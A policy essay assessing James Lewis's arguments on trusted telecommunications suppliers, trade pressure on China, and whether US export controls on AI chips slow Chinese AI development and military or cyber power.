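The State Department asked CSIS for a way to decide which telecommunications suppliers deserve trust, and Lewis directed the project. In 2020 a group of 25 experts from Asia, Europe and the United States produced CSIS's *Criteria for Security and Trust in Telecommunications Networks and Services*. The criteria rely mainly on public information. A supplier is more trustworthy if its home country has a democratically elected government, independent courts and a security partnership with the buyer's government. It is less trustworthy if its home country's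 laws compel it to cooperate with the state. Other criteria cover the company itself, such as whether its ownership is transparent and whether it depends on hidden subsidies. The group also lists precautions for buyers who choose an untrusted supplier anyway, including independent security assessments and strict access controls.

These criteria mostly concern the supplier and its country, and are applied before anyone examines the equipment. *Who Needs Trust for 5G?* (Mitchell, 2020) instead asks how far users need to trust the equipment at all, given examples such as the internet. Huawei had an obvious interest in that approach. *Don't Trust Anyone* (Purdy, Yordanov and Kler, 2020), written by two Huawei security executives and a former one, argues for trusting no one and discusses building resilient networks. Lewis partly agreed. He told the Senate that finding a way to communicate securely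 over networks with untrustworthy components was a central strategic goal. But encryption protects only the content of messages and does not stop a supplier from shutting a network down, a danger he stressed in later testimony.

By then Lewis was applying the argument to almost anything that connects to the internet. Lewis (2023), in *Safeguarding the Federal Software Supply Chain*, told a House Oversight subcommittee on November 29 that a Chinese supplier could spy, disrupt a service or withhold technology. To judge a product, he would ask whether anyone designs, operates or manages it from China, who controls its data, and what other data it can access. He was especially worried about Chinese software development kits, ready-made code that American programmers build into their own apps, because users can't see them.

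This makes the policy much harder to carry out than banning one company's cell towers. In *Securing Communications Networks from Foreign Adversaries*, Lewis acknowledged to a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee that pursuing companies one by one could produce a cumbersome bureaucracy and piecemeal results. He proposed starting with disclosure, including a "software bill of materials" that lists where a program's components come from. He expected progress to take years and did not think all Chinese technology was risky.

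### Closing markets and pressing China

The 2023 CSIS white paper extends the idea of trusted suppliers to trade in general. If spying is too widespread to prevent, Lewis reasoned, the West should deny China the profits by refusing to buy what it makes with stolen technology. His example was China's new commercial airliner. Foreign manufacturers had to produce aircraft jointly with Chinese companies to enter the Chinese market, and the Chinese companies learned how to build them. Lewis expected Beijing to support the airliner with subsidies and pressure on domestic airlines, and thought the only effective answer was to restrict the airliner's exports.

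Lewis admitted that proving which products depend on theft can be hard, and he left the task to intelligence agencies and company reports. He also wanted a lower standard of proof than trade law requires, based on China's behavior over decades. Under such a low standard, governments could exclude almost any advanced Chinese product, including those developed honestly.

Lewis based his legal case on Article XXI of the World Trade Organization's rules on goods, which lets a member take action "it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". He read this broadly enough to cover intellectual property theft and predatory trade. But the article limits such action to circumstances involving nuclear materials, arms and military supplies, and war or another emergency in international relations, with a separate clause for duties under the UN Charter. In 2019 a WTO panel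 ruled in a case between Ukraine and Russia that panels may check whether such circumstances exist. In December 2022 panels rejected the US claim that Article XXI justified its steel and aluminum tariffs. Lewis's paper, published in 2023, does not discuss these rulings. They may matter little in practice, because the WTO's appeals body has lacked the members to hear cases since 2019 and the United States stalled the steel rulings by appealing to it.

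Lewis wanted to combine market restrictions with constant diplomacy. His model was the 1990s effort to stop China from selling missiles, in which Western officials raised the issue at every level and in every meeting for several years. He admitted that China has since become stronger and more ideological, and that missile sales mattered less to it than stolen technology does now. He didn't mention that the United States had also imposed sanctions over missile transfers to Pakistan and lifted them in return for Chinese promises. The precedent is therefore weak evidence for what repeated diplomatic complaints can achieve without penalties.

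Lewis's own description of China raises a larger doubt about his 2023 program. He wrote that Beijing drops agreements that stop serving its interests, citing Hong Kong and the WTO, and that it has no incentive to change. In 2021 he had thought trade and cybersecurity agreements with China "not worth pursuing at this time" without strong verification and allied support. The 2023 program is consistent with these views only if closing Western markets gives China an incentive to change. To check compliance, Lewis proposed counting things like spying incidents, arrests and subsidies. But the program requires many governments to accept economic losses together for years, and he warned that China would wait out an inconsistent opponent.

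Washington has been inconsistent since then. Over 2025 the United States and China escalated their trade and technology restrictions and then negotiated to roll them back. Lewis had wanted spying to have consequences every time, but Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that the Trump administration held back new sanctions and export controls over Chinese cyberespionage for fear of upsetting the truce.

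China also had more leverage than Lewis expected. He expected it to retaliate and accepted this as a consequence of confrontation, but he believed that China needed the West at least as much as the West needed China. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes how Beijing built its own export control system from 2020, modeled heavily on the American one, and began licensing exports of raw materials such as gallium and graphite in 2023. *Export Controls Beyond Security* recounts that the United States, under pressure over rare earths, paused a rule that extended its restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted Chinese firms.

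These disputes have also hurt allies, and Europeans now have their own reasons to ask which suppliers they can trust. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, supplies Europe's car industry. Lawfare concludes from the crisis over the company that unilateral controls end up harming allies and that only joint responses can work. In March 2026, Polyakova wrote in *Meeting China's Tech Challenge* that American moves on trade, defense and technology had left allies afraid of losing access to US cloud computing and payment services.

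Some cooperation with allies continues. CEPA's *On Tech, the West Drifts Apart While China Sprints Ahead* welcomes two American-led initiatives, Pax Silica and the FORGE partnership on critical minerals, as steps toward building resilient supply chains with allies, which Lewis has wanted since at least 2021. Partners agree to build supply chains more readily than to shut out Chinese goods, because they receive investment instead of retaliation, but building supply chains gives China much less reason to change.

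## Is Lewis right that restricting AI chips does little good?

Lewis is right that the United States has done a poor job of keeping AI chips from China. The evidence up to late 2026 doesn't support his claim that the chips matter little. Chinese AI companies want them badly, and at least one expects to slow down sharply without them. His doubts about AI's military value are harder to test, though they seem less justified for hacking than for conventional war.

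### His argument, 2019 to 2023

In his 2019 comments to the Commerce Department, Lewis used AI as his example of research that no country owns. He described a network that included Britain, Canada, Israel and China, with Silicon Valley at its center. He thought closing off American research would slow it down and probably help other countries, and he warned against careless limits on foreign students and workers.

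That argument was about research and does not easily apply to chips. If everyone can read the algorithms, the hardware that runs them is one of the few things a government can still withhold.

In *The End of Export Controls*, published by CSIS in 2023, Lewis wrote that fears about China using advanced chips for AI reflect "a misunderstanding of artificial intelligence technology", but he didn't explain what the misunderstanding was. He predicted that the restrictions would work no better than the attempt twenty years earlier to stop China from building high-performance computers.

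In his white paper of the same year, also from CSIS, Lewis added the military argument that no single technology, AI included, guarantees an advantage in war. He wrote that a technology helps an army that has the doctrine and strategy to use it, and that the outcome also depends on other things, such as political will and the range of weapons. He therefore expected export controls to leave the military balance between the United States and China unchanged.

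But a technology can be worth withholding even if it doesn't guarantee victory. Lewis himself says that NATO restricted sales to the Soviet bloc to protect a small qualitative edge over a larger opponent. Supporters of chip controls need to show only that AI gives a similar edge.

### What he has said since January 2025

In its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have extended chip controls to most of the world, partly to stop China from getting chips through third countries. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* counts only 18 countries that escaped restrictions. China stayed under the existing ban, and most other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, would have faced limits on how much computing power they could import. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the rule also covered cloud access and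 model weights, the numbers that encode what a trained model has learned.

The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. David Sacks, the president's top AI adviser, complained that it restricted the spread of American technology worldwide, as CNAS's *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race* (2025) recounts. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wanted to keep the country tiers but treat partners like India better and do more against smuggling.

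Lewis discussed the rule on January 16, 2025, on a panel with an Oracle executive and a Semiconductor Industry Association official. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposed the rule, hosted the event. Its summary, *Balancing National Security and Economic Competitiveness in AI Export Controls* (2025), warned that the limits could hand markets to foreign chipmakers. That warning fits Lewis's earlier writing, but it is ITIF's, and his presence on the panel does not show that he agreed with it. CSIS, however, thought that Huawei and other Chinese firms could not replace Nvidia in the short term.

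The same caution applies to a panel on location checks for AI chips that ITIF held on July 16, 2025 with CEPA, where Lewis is a fellow. In one version of these checks, a server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which replies with a code that only it can produce. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. An exporter could use this to notice that a chip licensed for Malaysia was no longer there. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exporters to verify where their most advanced chips are.

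ITIF's *Geofencing AI Chips* (2025) warned that such requirements could push buyers toward suppliers outside the United States. There is some evidence that suspicion of American chips has political uses. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in one of the company's chips, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Supporters of the bill reply in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the bill forbids kill switches, but the passage they quote says only that the bill does not require them.

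The location checks look fairly cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate that they would need 100 to 500 servers, at about $25,000 a year each, or at most $12.5 million a year in total. Estimates of how soon companies could introduce the checks range from six months to three years.

Lewis welcomed the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan in CSIS's *Experts React* (2025), a set of short comments on the plan. He wrote that "technology denial and export controls won't preserve the U.S. lead" and argued that the United States should instead build AI infrastructure around the world so that American companies, not Chinese ones, capture the market. He accepted "reasonable restraints on chip manufacturing", which matches his 2023 advice to guard chip production but sell the chips. He did not mention location checks.

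Lewis read the plan selectively when he treated it as a turn away from denying technology to adversaries. The plan also said that the United States should deny them advanced computing power, as David Feith of the Hudson Institute pointed out to a Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream* (2026). The administration wanted to sell American AI to friendly countries and keep it from China.

By 2025 Lewis was also giving AI more weight, writing that the country that leads in building it will be the center of the global economy. That claim is compatible with his view that AI won't decide a war, but it makes his position on chips harder to defend. A Chinese company that is short of chips has trouble serving customers abroad, so withholding chips could help American companies win the market Lewis wants them to win.

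Supporters of chip sales answer that customers who build on Nvidia's hardware and software find it hard to switch. CNAS (2025) accepts that this creates some dependence but doubts that it can lock in China, whose government is determined to replace American suppliers. Lewis has not made the lock-in argument in detail, though his 2023 remark that Chinese manufacturers would rather buy American chips points toward it.

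In May 2026 Lewis spoke at a CSIS webcast on the recent summit between Trump and Xi. The announced topics in *EST Rapid Roundup* (2026) included China's growing role in innovation, cybersecurity and possible AI guardrails. The announcement doesn't include his position on chips, so his July 2025 comment remains the better guide to his current view.

### Does computing power limit frontier AI?

The best evidence for Lewis's view came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with leading American ones. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up AI development in China, because engineers there were learning to do more with limited computing power.

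RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) gave a different account. DeepSeek had a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips from before the controls, so its efficiency may have owed much to American hardware. The cost of one training run is also a poor measure of how many chips a company needs, because developers try many designs that fail and need more chips to serve users once a model is finished. Serving users can also produce data for training the next model. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

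Efficiency also helps whoever has the most chips. DeepSeek published many of its methods, and an American laboratory could apply them on a much larger scale.

Chinese companies have kept making their models more efficient. In November 2026 Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times that size. But according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI is also working on a larger model, GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, and the loss of computing power could push its release into 2027.

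The same report also attributes the delay to OpenAI and Anthropic making distillation harder. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, and Chinese developers have kept costs down partly by using it. To the extent that Chinese models depended on distillation, they relied on the results of American computing power, so their low cost is weaker evidence that a frontier developer needs few chips.

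Chatham House (2026) probably makes the strongest current case for Lewis's view. It argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, because smuggling undermines them and because they rest on an outdated, hardware-centered idea of AI. This nearly supplies the explanation that Lewis left out in 2023. But if it were right, Chinese companies should be losing interest in the best hardware, and they still go to great lengths to buy or rent it.

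Lewis's comparison with the old supercomputer controls is partly persuasive. Those controls failed partly because buyers could use older chips instead of the newest ones, and an AI company can do the same. According to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favors tight controls, getting the same performance this way takes more chips, more electricity and bigger data centers. China could manage this more easily if it could make enough chips of its own, but *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) cites reports that equipment shortages have limited its output of usable ones. The equipment controls that Lewis supports therefore make the chip controls he opposes more effective.

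### Have the controls kept computing power from China?

The evidence here favors Lewis more, because the US government kept changing its policy. Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to stay within US export limits. It was much weaker than Nvidia's best chips at training AI models, but its fast memory made it useful for running them at scale. The Trump administration blocked sales of the chip in April 2025 and let them resume three months later.

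In CEPA's *Chip Export Controls Don't Work*, Elly Rostoum welcomed the reversal and argued that the controls had hurt American exporters, sped up Chinese innovation and exposed the United States to retaliation over rare earths. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) had already called cutting American firms off from the entire Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease", while supporting a ban on sales to the Chinese military. Lewis took almost the same position in 2023.

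In December 2025 President Trump went further and approved sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, calculated that a million H200s would raise the AI computing power China installed in 2026 by 250 percent. It also warned that the new rule's formula, which capped sales to China at half the number sold in the United States, could allow sales of 2.5 million of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips if applied to them in 2027.

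In January 2026, Chinese officials initially told customs agents to keep the H200 out and told companies not to buy it unless they had to. For a short time, Beijing restricted Chinese companies' access to the chip more than Washington did. Late that month, the Chinese government cleared three of the country's largest technology companies to buy H200s, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner.

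Lewis wanted to sell China chips partly because restrictions encouraged it to build its own. This episode counts against that reason, because Beijing kept promoting Chinese chips when American ones were on offer. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that H200 sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term and do not appear to alter China's drive for self-sufficiency. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* concludes that strict controls would slow Chinese AI and now add little to that drive, because Beijing already assumes that Washington could cut it off at any time. This is the most direct current answer to Lewis, since it accepts that China wants its own chips and still gives a reason not to sell.

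Chinese companies could also rent computing power remotely. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* estimated that remote access could raise the computing power available to China by at least 60 percent in 2026. Such rentals were legal because BIS had held since 2009 that its powers did not cover cloud services. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China was also lawfully buying large numbers of advanced AI chips. The committee still described Chinese models as lagging, and it attributed the lag, China's weak chips and its dependence on foreign clouds to shortcomings in China's chipmaking equipment.

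The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers is meant to close the rental route by controlling the chips in those centers rather than the cloud service. BIS (2026) says the purpose is to bring remote access into line with the limits on shipping chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also makes it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

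The early signs favor Lewis's critics. The Chinese developer Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that it expects this to grow to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely. A delay that long would suggest that access to chips matters a good deal to Chinese AI. Asian data centers have also begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

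I would not put too much weight on the Moonshot figure, though.

The sources are anonymous, the forecast assumes a total loss of access, and BIS can still grant licenses. The time between releases is only a rough measure of how good the models are. The report appeared a week after the rule took effect, which left little time for results.

Lewis's 2023 prediction that the restrictions would not work therefore holds up fairly well over the next three years, but his explanation does not. He thought chips were too numerous and too easy to replace for controls to succeed. Smuggling was part of the problem, but China also got a lot of computing power through sales and rentals that American rules allowed. Washington can change those rules, as it did in November.

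### Does frontier AI change military or cyber power?

Lewis's emphasis on doctrine and organization is reasonable for conventional war. Bresnick (2024) studied what Chinese defense experts saw as the technological obstacles to using AI in war in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, and warned that it is hard to tell how much progress either country's military has made. Better models would not remove all of those obstacles. The Chinese armed forces would also get first access to whatever chips the country had, so a control that halves the total supply might set commercial developers back a lot while barely affecting the military.

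Lewis's critics tend to assert AI's military importance more than they demonstrate it. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a House committee in April 2026 that giving China cutting-edge AI chips was like "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race" (Bloomberg Law, *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China*, 2026). The comparison assumes that AI matters as much as rockets did. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* likewise assumes that AI plays a growing role in military and cyber capabilities, then examines whether controls can slow China down.

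The premise is easier to support for cyber operations. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organizations. Lewis's point about doctrine has less force here, because China already has the organizations and targets, and already hacks on a large scale. In his 2023 white paper, he complained that counterintelligence agencies struggled to keep up with the volume of Chinese espionage, and an AI model that does most of a hacker's work can increase that volume.

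Chip controls would not have stopped this campaign, because the hackers used an American company's model. The controls matter more for whether China can run comparable models of its own, since no American company could detect misuse of those models and close the hackers' accounts.
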